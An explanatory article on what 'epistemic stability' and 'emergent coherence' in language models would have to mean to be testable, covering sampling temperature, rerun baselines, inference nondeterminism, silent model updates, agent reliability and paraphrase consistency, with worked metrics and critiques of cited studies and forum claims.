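# Epistemic Stability and Emergent Coherence in Language Models: What the Terms Must Mean to Be Tested

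## What do people mean by epistemic stability and emergent coherence?

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, generate text by predicting, piece by piece, how a given text continues. Researchers, engineers and ordinary users use "epistemic stability" and "emergent coherence" to describe a certain steadiness in what these models write. Roughly, people call a model epistemically stable when its judgement on a question doesn't change unless something relevant does, and they speak of emergent coherence when the parts of its output fit together in a way that nobody deliberately arranged. Neither phrase has a settled definition. This matters because people use them to make factual claims about models as well as for loose praise, and it is fair to ask what observation would count against a factual claim.

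One example is Coherence Mind's *Emergent stability patterns in extended AI interaction* (2024), a short "lab note" on a website about long conversations with chatbots. Coherence Mind reported that certain conversational trajectories "appeared to 'hold' across time" although the user's inputs changed a good deal on the surface, and that some configurations of interaction seemed more stable than expected. Coherence Mind disclaimed any suggestion of identity or intention and put off all hypotheses until further observation.

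Still, nobody could check the claim. The note contains no transcript or measurement, and it doesn't specify whether the model's opinions, its tone or the topic stayed stable. The description would fit a conversation in which the model kept its manner but reversed every opinion, or the reverse. "More stable than expected" also presupposes a figure for the expected stability, and Coherence Mind gave none. Working out what that figure might be requires some knowledge of how a chatbot produces a reply.

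### Tokens, temperature and the transcript

A model handles text as tokens, chunks that are usually a short word or a fragment of a longer one. At each step the network computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The software converts the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random according to them, appends it to the text and starts over. This drawing is called sampling, and a setting called temperature controls how often it lands on unlikely tokens. With z_i for the logit of token i and τ for the temperature, Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Epistemic Stability*, give the probability of drawing token i as

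p_i = exp(z_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(z_j / τ)

Suppose a model has to answer yes or no, and the two tokens have logits 2 and 1, with all other tokens negligible. At temperature τ = 1, the answer is yes about 73% of the time. This rises to 88% at τ = 0.5 and falls to 62% at τ = 2. Two runs of the same prompt disagree about 39% of the time at τ = 1 and 21% of the time at τ = 0.5. The flip rate is the share of questions on which the answer changes, and the rerun baseline is the flip rate when a prompt is rerun unchanged. A low temperature makes answers more repeatable, but as Freeman and colleagues point out, it does not correct errors the model absorbed in training, so the model repeats those errors very reliably.

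The context window is the maximum number of tokens the network can take in at once. During ordinary use, the network's parameters do not change, and it carries nothing over from one reply to the next. Each time the user sends a message, the software feeds in the whole transcript, including the model's earlier replies, and the network computes the new reply from that. Providers store intermediate results to avoid repeating work, but this does not change what the reply depends on. When a conversation outgrows the window, the product has to drop or condense the oldest part. A session is one conversation with its own context, and a new session starts without the earlier transcript unless a memory feature supplies some of it.

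So persistence is normal within a session. *Threshold Behavior and Emergent Identity in Conversational AI* is a document that a user had ChatGPT write about a chat of over 20 hours and then posted on OpenAI's user forum. It lists words such as "threshold" and "resonance" that kept coming back, and presents this as a symbolic structure persisting outside the context window. But a word that turns up every few replies never leaves the window, because recent occurrences remain when the early ones drop out, and the network continues from those. In *The Reflective Threshold*, an account on the forum LessWrong of a 37-part exchange with ChatGPT, the user described the outcome as "emergent continuity", but the text that carried the continuity was fragments of earlier conversations that the user had pasted back in by hand.

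### What stays stable, and against what?

Epistemic stability, in the sense that one can test, is the degree to which a model's judgement stays the same under changes that are irrelevant to the question and shifts under changes that are relevant. The second requirement is necessary because a program that answered "yes" to everything would meet the first perfectly. Any measure of stability applies only to the particular set of deliberate changes, or perturbations, used to test it. "Judgement" and "belief" here refer to what a researcher can read off from a model's answers or internal states, and imply nothing about experience.

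People who write about stability consider different perturbations. Freeman and colleagues, at the heating and cooling manufacturer Trane Technologies, consider repeated runs. By stability they mean the degree to which an engineering procedure yields consistent, repeatable and defensible results. Their example of instability is a system that gives the correct diagnosis 95% of the time and then a radically different, wrong explanation on the next identical request. One of their methods resamples a prompt until two consecutive answers reach a similarity score of 0.85 or it has made five attempts. They acknowledge that such agreement does not guarantee correctness. Their main results measure the share of 100 runs in which the same model, acting as judge, rated the improved procedure's output better than the output of a plain prompt, and that share could be 100% even if the procedure's outputs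 differed from run to run.

Björling (2025), in *Output Convergence*, adds rewordings and changes of context. LessWrong's moderators rejected the post under their rule against text produced with heavy help from a language model and their quality bar for writing on AI. It is evidence only of how people use the terms, but its definitions are clearer than most. Björling separates three cases: slightly varied inputs with a fixed random seed (the number that starts the random draws, so that the same seed reproduces them), a fixed input with varied seeds, and a fixed request in varied surroundings. In the second and third cases, answers may differ in length or focus as long as they do not contradict one another, which is a much looser standard than 0.85 similarity. One of Björling's examples is that "Please analyse this text" and "Please rebut this text" should not produce radically contradictory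 assessments. This is doubtful, because the second request asks for a one-sided case, and a competent human would supply one without having changed their mind. Someone has to decide which changes "should not matter", and defend that choice, before any measuring starts.

*Frame Stability*, a post on the forum of the model-sharing company Hugging Face, defines its subject as keeping a chosen stance and set of assumptions across turns under pressure from the user. It adds that a stable frame may still update, which is an informal version of the same two-sided requirement.

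Stability can also be measured from a model's internal activations instead of its answers. In *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) train a probe, a small classifier that reads a property from those activations, to separate true statements from the rest. They measure how far the probe's dividing line shifts when the working definition of truth changes. A model could do well on this test and badly on repeated questions, or the other way round.

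The most exact use of the phrase comes from formal logic. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) had models write proofs that a program can check line by line. In one proof, GPT-5.2 inferred A15 from "A16 or A15". Asked separately whether that inference is valid, the same model said it is not and gave a counterexample in which A16 is true and A15 is false. Arkoudas and Batzoglou repeated this with nine leading models, taking one faulty step from each failed proof that contained a logical error, for a total of 928 steps. Every model rejected all of its own faulty steps, and no model's average rating reached 2 on a difficulty scale from 1 to 5. The counterexamples are important because a model that rejected every inference it was shown would also have scored 100%. Arkoudas and Batzoglou call this epistemic *instability*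 because the model's judgement of the same inference depends on whether it is writing a proof or answering a question. Rerunning the isolated question would not have revealed the problem, since GPT-5.2 answered it correctly each time they asked.

Chatbot users often mean stability across sessions. In *Emergence in GPT-4o*, a thread on OpenAI's forum that expresses its users' views and not the company's, a user called Jules describes a tone and sense of identity that came back over several months with the memory feature off. Jules allows that their own prompts may have primed it. Jules also pasted in an excerpt from an acquaintance's GPT-4o chat, in which the model had taken on a persona called Lyra, and asked the model whether it recognised the tone. It replied, "That's me talking to you." When Jules then asked it to choose a feminine name, it chose Lyra, which Jules says had never appeared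 in their conversations.

Jules was understandably impressed by this, but concedes that it could be a coincidence. Both accounts were using GPT-4o, which is enough to explain the similar tone. The name is harder to assess, because the thread doesn't report how often GPT-4o picks "Lyra" in a fresh session when asked for a feminine name without seeing any excerpt. If it does so one time in ten, the incident could easily be a coincidence. If the rate is one in a hundred thousand, something in the excerpt probably pointed to the name, and it would be worth finding out what. A few hundred fresh sessions would have helped distinguish these cases. Another participant reports that the same voice returns in new chats and becomes clearer "the more mutual recognition is extended", which sounds much like the user supplying the cue.

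### Coherent in which way, emergent in which sense?

"Coherence" covers at least four properties. When people apply it to a piece of writing, they usually mean textual coherence, which is being readable, connected and on topic. The "internal coherence" in *Threshold Behavior and Emergent Identity in Conversational AI* seems to be mostly this kind, since the paper's evidence consists of rhythm, tone and vocabulary. Logical coherence means that a model's answers to related questions don't contradict each other. Probabilistic coherence means that its probabilities obey the laws of probability. A model that puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 70% and the chance of no rain at 40% violates them. Preference coherence is the degree to which one consistent ranking can describe the model's choices. No such ranking exists for a model that picks A over B, B over C and C over A.

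A text can have the first of these without the others, and it can have several of them and still be false. Freeman and colleagues saw this in production when a single model handled several steps of an incident analysis in one call. An error in an early step spread to later ones and produced a "coherent but wrong post-mortem".

Three groups of people use "emergent" to mean different things. The best-known sense concerns scale. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) quotes the standard definition, which is that emergent abilities are absent in smaller models, present in larger ones, and impossible to predict by extrapolating from the smaller ones. A current textbook, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), defines this in terms of performance that stays at chance up to a certain scale and then rises well above chance. It also notes that other researchers attribute the suddenness to the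 choice of metric. In the second sense, a property is emergent if it appears without anyone having trained for it. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) covers this sense in its chapter on structured internal computations that form spontaneously in training. In the third sense, a property is emergent if it arises in the course of an interaction, as in the same survey's chapter on conventions that form among interacting agents.

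Coherence Mind and the forum users can only mean the third sense. A model's size and training do not change during a conversation, so a chat log cannot provide evidence about the other two. Experiments have found behaviour that fits the third sense. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) let seven models debate 20 controversial topics, with copies of themselves and with each other, and tracked the models' stances, style and internal representations. They found that a model talking to itself settles into behaviour characteristic of that model, whatever the topic. This resembles the "latent attractor states" Jules had guessed at in the forum thread, but Ko and Geiping also varied the topics and partners, which makes it possible to see what stays the same when those change.

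A stricter tradition requires more than surprise to call something emergent. *Large Language Models and Emergence* draws on the study of complex systems, where a higher-level description emerges if it works without the details underneath, as an engineer can build a bridge without quantum mechanics. By that standard, the paper concludes that language models show emergent capability at best, and that their emergent intelligence remains unproven.

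### The same confusion among researchers

Professional research is vague too. Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency in Language Models*, surveyed research from 2019 to 2025 on consistency, the agreement between a model's answers to the same or equivalent questions, and found no commonly accepted definition. Some researchers invent a definition to suit their task, others adopt one too broad to exclude much, and some give none. The resulting notions cover different behaviour and sometimes contradict each other. Novikova and colleagues sort them into a logical group, where formal rules apply (a model that accepts a statement should reject its negation), and an informal group, which includes notions such as moral consistency across similar situations.

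The literature is more uniform on method, and nearly every study uses one of two designs. A researcher can vary the input, by writing paraphrases or otherwise equivalent prompts, or can keep the input fixed and sample the output many times. Novikova and colleagues warn that the second design can exaggerate inconsistency at high temperature, which makes the model produce tokens it would not normally produce. In the yes-or-no example above, raising τ from 1 to 2 increases the disagreement between identical runs from 39% to 47%. In the first design, every paraphrase also brings a new random draw unless the experimenter switches sampling off. If paraphrases flip 12% of answers and reruns of the same prompt flip 10%, the paraphrasing has had very little effect.

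The rule for counting two answers as the same has changed as well. Early studies matched tokens, so "Paris" and "the French capital" counted as different answers. Later studies compare meanings, usually by scoring pairs of outputs for similarity or contradiction and averaging the scores. Outputs that look unstable under token matching can therefore look stable when their meanings are compared.

### Five things a testable claim has to name

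These difficulties suggest that a claim about stability or coherence becomes testable only once it specifies the judgement measured, the changes applied, the rule for deciding whether two answers are the same, the score, and the comparison that would refute it. Coherence Mind's claim can be put into this form, and the specifics in the right-hand column are one of many ways to do so.

| What the claim must name | In Coherence Mind's note | A version that could fail |
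|---|---|---|
| The judgement measured | A "trajectory" | The model's yes-or-no verdict on a fixed final question, for 100 questions, each at the end of its own long conversation |
| The changes applied | Surface inputs that "changed significantly" | Two sets of late user messages that differ in wording and tone, neither with new evidence |
| The rule for "same answer" | None | The same option; a refusal counts as a third option |
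| The score | None | The flip rate between the two sets of messages |
| The comparison that would refute it | "Than expected" | The flip rate for the same late messages in a new session, without the earlier conversation |

The claim is now that a long earlier conversation lowers the flip rate. It is false if the flip rate is just as high with the earlier conversation as without it. Running each prompt again unchanged shows how much of either rate is sampling noise. Whether such a score measures epistemic stability is a separate question of construct validity, the extent to which a score measures the property it is named after.

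Even if the flip rate is lower, the model could simply be repeating its previous verdicts, which may be in its input as part of the earlier conversation. To test this, researchers could add a condition that replaces the earlier conversation with a transcript of the same length and with the same verdicts, produced by a different model with a different user. If this transcript lowers the flip rate just as much, the stability comes from the text in the context window, and there is no need to suppose that anything special developed between the original user and model.

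## Does a model give the same answer when it is asked again?

The simplest test of stability is to send a model the same prompt several times, each time in a new session, and count how often the answers agree. The disagreement rate is the rerun baseline for every other test.

Suppose the possible answers to a question come up with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on. Two independent runs both give answer k with probability p_k², so the chance that the two runs agree, the pairwise agreement, is

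C = Σ_k p_k²

For a model that gives three answers with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, C = 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54. The rerun baseline for this question is 46%, even though one answer is clearly the most likely. A researcher usually doesn't know the probabilities and has to count agreeing pairs. If ten runs split 7–2–1, then 22 of the 45 pairs agree, or 49%. Adding up the squares of the observed shares would give 54%, which is too high because it also counts each run as agreeing with itself. This error is larger with fewer runs.

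Other scores are in use, and their numbers are not interchangeable. Say a model answers yes four times and no once. A single run matches the majority 80% of the time, but only 60% of pairs agree. The "inconsistency rate" in *LLM4Trust* (2026) is the share of questions whose five outputs are not all identical, so this question would count as simply inconsistent. (Majority voting and semantic entropy use the same spread of answers to judge whether an answer is right, which is a separate matter.)

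### What repeated runs have found

The baseline depends heavily on temperature. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested whether Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, refuses the same requests each time. A single run matched the combined result of five runs 98.7% of the time at temperature 0, 92.8% at 0.7 and 90.3% at 1. These figures slightly overstate the model's consistency because the single run is one of the five. The baseline also depends on the model and the task, so one study's baseline can't be carried over to another. In *AI-Based Measurement of Innovation* (2025), the consistency of Mistral Large fell from 0.973 at temperature 0 to 0.828 at 1.5 in one study and from 0.911 to 0.611 in another, while that of the GPT models hardly changed.

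An average can stay nearly the same even when individual answers change. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2 marked physics answers, and its average error without a reference solution stayed between 0.185 and 0.197 at temperatures 0, 0.4 and 0.8. Individual students could still get different marks on each run if the errors balanced out.

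Dalla Pria, Nelson and Ivanek (2026) tested newer models in *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash*. They took 15 questions about bird flu from public Reddit discussions and asked each model every question 30 times at temperature 1. Software then converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a direction. Texts with similar content get similar directions. The average similarity between answers to the same question was very high, at 0.93 to 0.97, and the researchers conclude that the chatbots are semantically stable sources on this subject.

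I̶t is doubtful that the score supports this.

Dalla Pria and colleagues rescaled the similarity scores from a range of −1 to 1 to a range of 0 to 1, so two texts with nothing in common would score about 0.5, and 0.93 corresponds to a raw similarity of 0.86. More importantly, the score could miss a change of verdict. One of the questions was whether thoroughly cooked meat from infected poultry is safe to eat. A "yes" answer and a "no" answer would share their subject and most of their vocabulary, so they could well score as similar. The score shows that the answers were similar in content, but showing that the verdict stayed the same would require sorting them into "yes", "no" and "it depends", and computing C.

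Oddly, the study also found that GPT-5's answers scored as more alike across five rewordings of a question than across exact repeats. This is probably an artefact of the calculation, rather than evidence that rewording a question stabilises the answer. For the rewordings, Dalla Pria and colleagues averaged 30 answers into one point before comparing, which removes most of the run-to-run noise, but for the repeats they compared individual answers. The repeats would be a useful baseline only if they were averaged in the same way.

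### Why temperature zero is not enough

Identical prompts often produce different text even at temperature zero, where the sampling formula would divide by zero, so the software normally skips the random draw and takes the token with the highest logit. *AIn't Nothing But a Survey?* (2025) had three models from 2024 sort German survey responses twice, with temperature zero and a fixed seed both times. Only Mistral NeMo reproduced its classifications exactly. GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 came close, with reliability coefficients of about 0.99 and 0.95, where 1 is perfect.

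Horace He's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) traces the remaining variation to the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because rounding removes the 0.1, while doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. In one demonstration, summing the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders produced 102 different totals.

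For a given batch size, the operations a model uses to generate text fix their order of addition in advance. When Thinking Machines Lab repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics chip, the result was exactly the same each time. The order therefore does not depend on which of the chip's many parallel cores finishes first, which was a common explanation for why it changes between runs.

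A server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and the size of the batch varies. With a large batch, each core can take its own share of the requests and work through each sum from start to finish. With a small batch, some cores would sit idle, so the software splits a long sum among several of them and then adds up the partial totals. Adding the numbers in a different order changes the rounding slightly. A user's logits therefore depend on how busy the server is, which the user can neither see nor control.

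A change in a distant decimal place usually has no visible effect, because it matters only when the two most likely tokens are nearly tied. But once one token differs, the two runs continue from different text, and the rest of their answers can differ widely. Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different completions. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 placed his birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City".

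Agreement in this example also depends heavily on what counts as the "same answer". The most common completion appeared 78 times, so at most 8% of pairs can have been identical as whole texts. At the first point where any completions differ, 98% of pairs agree. Because Queens is part of New York City, none of the completions disagree about the birthplace.

The lab fixed this by rewriting the three kinds of operation that involve long sums (normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention) so that the order of addition is the same for every batch size. In attention, for example, the software used to split a sum of 1,000 items into however many equal pieces would keep the cores busy. The new version always uses pieces of a fixed size, say three of 256 and one of 232. With this change, all 1,000 completions were identical, but the software ran more slowly. A test batch on a smaller model took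 55 seconds at first and 42 after some tuning, compared with 26 without the change. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a widely available program for running models, adopted the approach in the same month.

This is useful to anyone who wants to repeat an experiment, but it reveals little about how stable a judgement is. Suppose a model's yes and no have probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49. On a deterministic server at temperature zero, it answers yes every time, and C = 1. At temperature 1, C = 0.50, the same as for a coin. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) makes the general point that the settings with the highest reliability may be the least representative of ordinary use. Some services also store responses and return the stored copy when the same request arrives again, which produces perfect agreement even though the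 model ran only once. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) lists this as a threat to validity.

### Measuring how close the choice was

Repeated runs are an expensive way to discover a near-tie. With access to the network's internals, a researcher can look for one directly. The last layer of the network produces a list of numbers h, the hidden state, and each token i has its own fixed list w_i. Multiplying the two lists together, entry by entry, and adding up gives the logit z_i. For token 2 to overtake token 1, something has to disturb h by at least

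(z₁ − z₂) / ‖w₁ − w₂‖

which is the gap between the logits divided by the distance between the two tokens' lists.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, propose a related measure, the Token Constraint Bound. (The machine-learning conference ICLR lists the paper as *How Stable is the Next Token?*.) Its formula is

δ = ε / √( Σ_i o_i² ‖w_i − μ‖² )

Here o_i is the probability of token i, μ is the average of all the tokens' lists weighted by those probabilities, and ε is the change in the probabilities that one is willing to tolerate. To a first approximation, the formula limits the change in the whole set of probabilities, although Liu and colleagues describe δ as the largest disturbance the hidden state can take before the top prediction changes significantly. The top prediction can change while the overall change stays within ε. In the yes-or-no model with logits 2 and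 1, if D is the distance between the two tokens' lists, a disturbance of 1/D is enough to flip the answer, but the Token Constraint Bound, with ε = 1 as in the paper's experiments, is 3.6/D. Even for an exact tie, where the slightest disturbance can decide the answer, the bound is 2.8/D.

A bigger problem with reading δ as stability is that a high value can mean either a clear favourite or hardly any preference among a great many tokens. Liu and colleagues measure the spread of the probabilities with an "effective vocabulary size", 1/Σo_i², which is 1/C for the next token. Across 309 varied prompts to Llama 3.1 8B, this number had a correlation of 0.95 with δ, so δ tended to be highest where two random draws would be least likely to agree. δ followed the gap between the top two logits only on a set of 360 prompts built to produce confident predictions, with a correlation of 0.62.

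The measure does seem useful for choosing prompts. Liu and colleagues compared prompts tuned with the help of δ against prompts tuned to make the right answer as probable as possible. Average accuracy was almost equal, at 0.72 and 0.70, but when they perturbed the prompts, worst-case accuracy was 0.65 for those tuned with δ and 0.40 for the others. However, δ does not show whether answers are correct. On one arithmetic problem, adding the clarification "7 days" lowered accuracy from 100% to 0% and raised δ from 8 to 47. Another version of the prompt also produced only wrong answers, with a δ of about 49,000.

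### New sessions, memory and silent updates

A new chat without a memory feature is one more run of the same prompt, so its answers should vary no more than the rerun baseline. To measure the effect of a memory feature, a researcher could open a few dozen fresh sessions with memory on and as many with it off, ask the same question in each, and check whether agreement between the two groups is lower than agreement within them. The bird flu study can't measure this effect because Dalla Pria and colleagues used the providers' programming interfaces (APIs), where a request normally contains only what the researcher puts in. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* recommends APIs for this kind of control. The advice is sound for studying a model, but API tests don't cover the chat products that most people use.

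Over weeks or months, the model itself may change. *RADE* (2026) proposes a simple drift statistic for this, the probability that two consecutive versions give different outcomes for the same request:

D = Pr[g_t(x) ≠ g_{t+1}(x)]

where g_t(x) is what version t does with request x, such as answering it or passing it to a human. *RADE* points out that a nonzero D isn't a failure in itself, since an update may change outcomes for the better. Sampling noise complicates it further. If the old and the new version both give three answers with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, nothing has changed and D is still 0.46. If the new version swaps the first two probabilities, D rises to 0.71. Only the excess over the rerun baseline is evidence of a change.

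In the best-known case, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou tested GPT-4 in March 2023 and again in June. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) recounts that the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10%. This is a large change in behaviour, but not necessarily in ability, because extra text or formatting around correct code is enough to stop it running.

Monitoring has since become much cheaper. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send a model the single letter "x", request one token back, and record the logarithms of the probabilities of the most likely tokens. These fluctuate even when nothing has changed, so the method compares averages over several requests and estimates how often randomly reshuffling the two samples would produce as large a difference. In laboratory tests it could detect a single step of additional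 training. Chauvin and colleagues then checked 189 hosted models every hour for more than four months. They found 9 changes across 14 models at the provider Fireworks, or 2.2 per model per year, and 11 across 71 at Chutes, or 0.8 per model per year. The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware or software, and many of these changes may not have altered any answer that mattered to users.

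Most services, however, don't reveal token probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) uses only the output, with prompts called "border inputs" for which the model's most likely tokens are nearly tied. The responses to these prompts are very sensitive to any change in the model, though they are poor evidence of its beliefs.

Users could avoid some of this by requesting a fixed version. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine providers and found that all of them offer versioned names, but only five document a version that users can pin. Only two publish a full list of which version each general name points to. The name "deepseek-chat", for example, has been available since May 2024, while DeepSeek has replaced the model behind it several times. None of the nine gave outsiders a way to verify that the model they reach is the one in the published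 safety evaluations. Temperature zero and a fixed seed do not help, because they only reduce variation within one version. A test-retest study that runs over several months therefore measures the provider's updates along with the model's consistency, unless it also repeats each prompt many times on the same day.

### When every attempt has to succeed

Rerun noise is more serious for agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps with tools such as a web browser or a database. If a customer-service agent handles a refund correctly nine times out of ten, and the attempts are independent, it has a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of getting eight such requests all right. Researchers write the probability that all k attempts succeed as pass^k. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which would be above 99.99% for the same agent over eight attempts.

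An average success rate of 90% doesn't show whether an agent fails on the same tasks each time. An agent that always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails on the rest has an all-of-eight score (the share of tasks it completes in all eight attempts) of 0.90, and its owner can learn which tasks not to give it. Distinguishing this agent from one whose failures vary between attempts requires repeating each task.

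Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, did so with 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They ran every task five times, on 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistance that involves web browsing, and 26 from τ-bench, which simulates customer service. Their outcome consistency is the average over tasks of

(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs that succeeded. This equals 2C − 1, so it is pairwise agreement rescaled to put a coin toss at 0 and perfect repetition at 1. An agent with p = 0.9 on every task would score 0.64. With only five runs per task the score comes out somewhat too high, and an agent that really did toss a coin would average 0.2.

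Rabanser and colleagues found low outcome consistency in all the models. Their overall reliability score, which also covers robustness to disturbances and how well an agent's confidence predicts its success, improved only slightly over 24 months of releases. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA, although accuracy rose steadily on both. Across runs of the same task, agents used much the same mix of actions but in different orders, and the amount of computation varied a lot, especially on GAIA.

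Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways of solving a task. Another possible explanation is that a weak model fails the same hard tasks every time, and the formula gives consistent failure a perfect score. They see signs of this in some models on GAIA's harder levels. Reports should therefore always show accuracy next to outcome consistency.

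Two features of the set-up make it hard to tell how much of the inconsistency comes from the models. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero where they could, but reasoning models don't allow this and ran at their default settings. The agents' surroundings also varied, because GAIA agents browse the live web and the simulated customers in τ-bench can phrase their messages differently between runs. Saving the web pages from one run and reusing them in later runs would remove at least part of that variation.

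## Does the answer survive a rewording of the question?

Two people who want the same fact will usually word the question differently. If a model's answer changes with the wording, it is changing for an irrelevant reason. An early test of this was ParaRel, a collection of fill-in-the-blank factual statements with several wordings for each fact. Yanai Elazar and colleagues published it in 2021 and found that the language models of the time often completed equivalent statements inconsistently.

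Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, ran a more demanding version in which models answer whole questions in free text. They used four benchmarks: SimpleQA (short factual questions), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH-500 (harder mathematics). Their 13 models ranged from the tiny Qwen 3 0.6B to GPT-4.1, from April 2025, and all were well behind the frontier when the paper appeared in July 2026.

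Faghih and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini write the paraphrases, each time giving it a hint such as "reorder the clauses" or a tone such as formal or casual. They discarded any paraphrase whose word overlap with the original was 80% or more. GPT-4.1-mini then judged whether the paraphrase and the original asked for exactly the same thing, and a smaller model trained to detect entailment checked that each followed from the other. Five people reviewed about 1,250 pairs and agreed with the automatic checks on 92% to 98% of them, depending on the benchmark. On GSM8K, this left about eight paraphrases per question.

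### How a steady average hides changing answers

Suppose a model answers ten questions in three wordings each, with these results:

| Question | Original wording | Paraphrase 1 | Paraphrase 2 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | right | right | right | right |
| 6 | right | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| 7 | right | right | wrong | right |
| 8 | wrong | right | right | right |
| 9 | wrong | wrong | right | wrong |
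| 10 | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

Accuracy is the same in every column, but questions 6 to 9 get both right and wrong answers, so 40% of the sets conflict. On questions 6 and 8, the answer to the original wording differs from the majority answer, which gives a mismatch rate of 20%. Of the seven original answers that were right, one (14%) differs from the majority. Faghih and colleagues call this figure a flip rate, although it covers only questions the model first got right. The model is right at least once on nine questions (90%) and every time on five (50%), so the reliability gap is 40 percentage points.

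The real results are similar. Average accuracy across wordings was usually within 5 points of accuracy on the original wording, and always within 7.3. But the mismatch rate reached 23%, and up to 47% of sets contained conflicting labels, both with Qwen 3 0.6B. GPT-4.1 had mismatch rates of 14% on SimpleQA, 9% on TruthfulQA, 3% on GSM8K and 5% on MATH-500. On TruthfulQA, it answered 76% of questions correctly in the original wording, 86% in at least one wording and 59% in every wording. The difference between the last two figures is a reliability gap of 27 points.

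The conflict rates need more caution than the mismatch rates because some of the reported figures are inconsistent. The main results give GPT-4.1 a conflict rate of 21% on TruthfulQA, which is impossible if 27% of the sets contain both a correct answer and one that isn't. The appendices also give two values, 70% and 87%, for the share of GSM8K questions that GPT-4.1 gets right in every wording.

A conflict can also occur without a correct answer. On the two factual benchmarks, answers are labelled correct, incorrect or not attempted. Qwen 3 1.7B had conflicting labels on 47% of SimpleQA sets but was right at least once on only 2.4% of the questions, so nearly all of its conflicts were between a wrong answer and no answer. These conflicts matter to a user, who would much rather read "I don't know" than a wrong date, but they aren't cases where the model knows the answer under one wording and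 not under another.

The reliability gap has the further drawback that it grows with the number of wordings, just as an agent is less likely to succeed at every attempt when there are more attempts. In a follow-up from October, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, deal with this by fixing the number of attempts, k. If A is the share of a question's wordings that the model answers correctly, then, averaging over questions,

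Reliable@k = average of A^k

Access@k = average of 1 − (1 − A)^k

Reliable@5 and Access@5 correspond to pass^k and pass@k in agent testing, but with a new wording for each attempt. Among 118 pairs of models with nearly equal average accuracy across wordings, the two metrics ranked the models in opposite orders in 53% of cases.

### Paraphrases that change the question

If a paraphrase of a word problem leaves out a number, a model that answers it sensibly will count as inconsistent. Even a low rate of such errors can greatly inflate the conflict rate. On GSM8K, the human annotators disagreed with the automatic checks on 7.6% of pairs. If these were all faulty paraphrases that the checks had missed, and they occurred independently, then 1 − 0.924⁸, or 47%, of sets of eight would contain at least one. That could account for the whole conflict rate of a strong model. The majority vote is much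 less sensitive to these errors, because one bad paraphrase seldom changes it.

This seems to have happened to some extent in the GSM8K results. For all 13 models, average accuracy across wordings was 3.3 to 6.4 points lower than on the original, and the strong models lost about as much as the weak ones. For most models, the majority vote recovered most of the loss. A few paraphrases that had lost information every model needs would produce this pattern. Memorisation could also contribute, since the models may have seen the original wording in training. But Faghih and colleagues point out that it can't be the only cause of the inconsistency, because models also fail on original wordings and succeed on paraphrases.

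They tested the objection by keeping only the GSM8K paraphrases that GPT-5 also accepted, which raised agreement with the human annotators to about 98%. They conclude that the patterns stay the same. This is right for weak models such as Llama 3 8B, whose mismatch rate went from 13.7% to 13.1%. But the rate fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini, so about a third of the first model's mismatches and about half of the second's seem to have come from bad paraphrases.

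Some questions are also unclear in any wording. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compares the labels that models give to the same texts under different prompts. The labels generally varied more across prompts for texts on which human coders also disagreed, although the strength and direction of this relationship varied between models. A change of label under a new prompt is weaker evidence of a defect in the model when the text is borderline.

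### Subtracting the noise of a rerun

The July paper has no rerun baseline. It relies on temperature-zero decoding, which still leaves some variation between reruns, as several studies cited in *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026) found.

It is easy to work out what the baseline contributes. Suppose a model has probability p of answering correctly under one wording of a question and q under another. One run of each will disagree about correctness with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Two runs of the same wording will disagree with probability 2p(1 − p) for the first wording and 2q(1 − q) for the second, which averages to p(1 − p) + q(1 − q). Subtracting this baseline leaves

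(p − q)²

If the model is right half the time under either wording, its answers to different wordings disagree in 50% of cases, but so do its answers when the same wording is rerun, so the excess is zero. If it is always right under one wording and never under the other, the excess is 100%. The subtraction therefore isolates how much the wording changes the model's chance of success.

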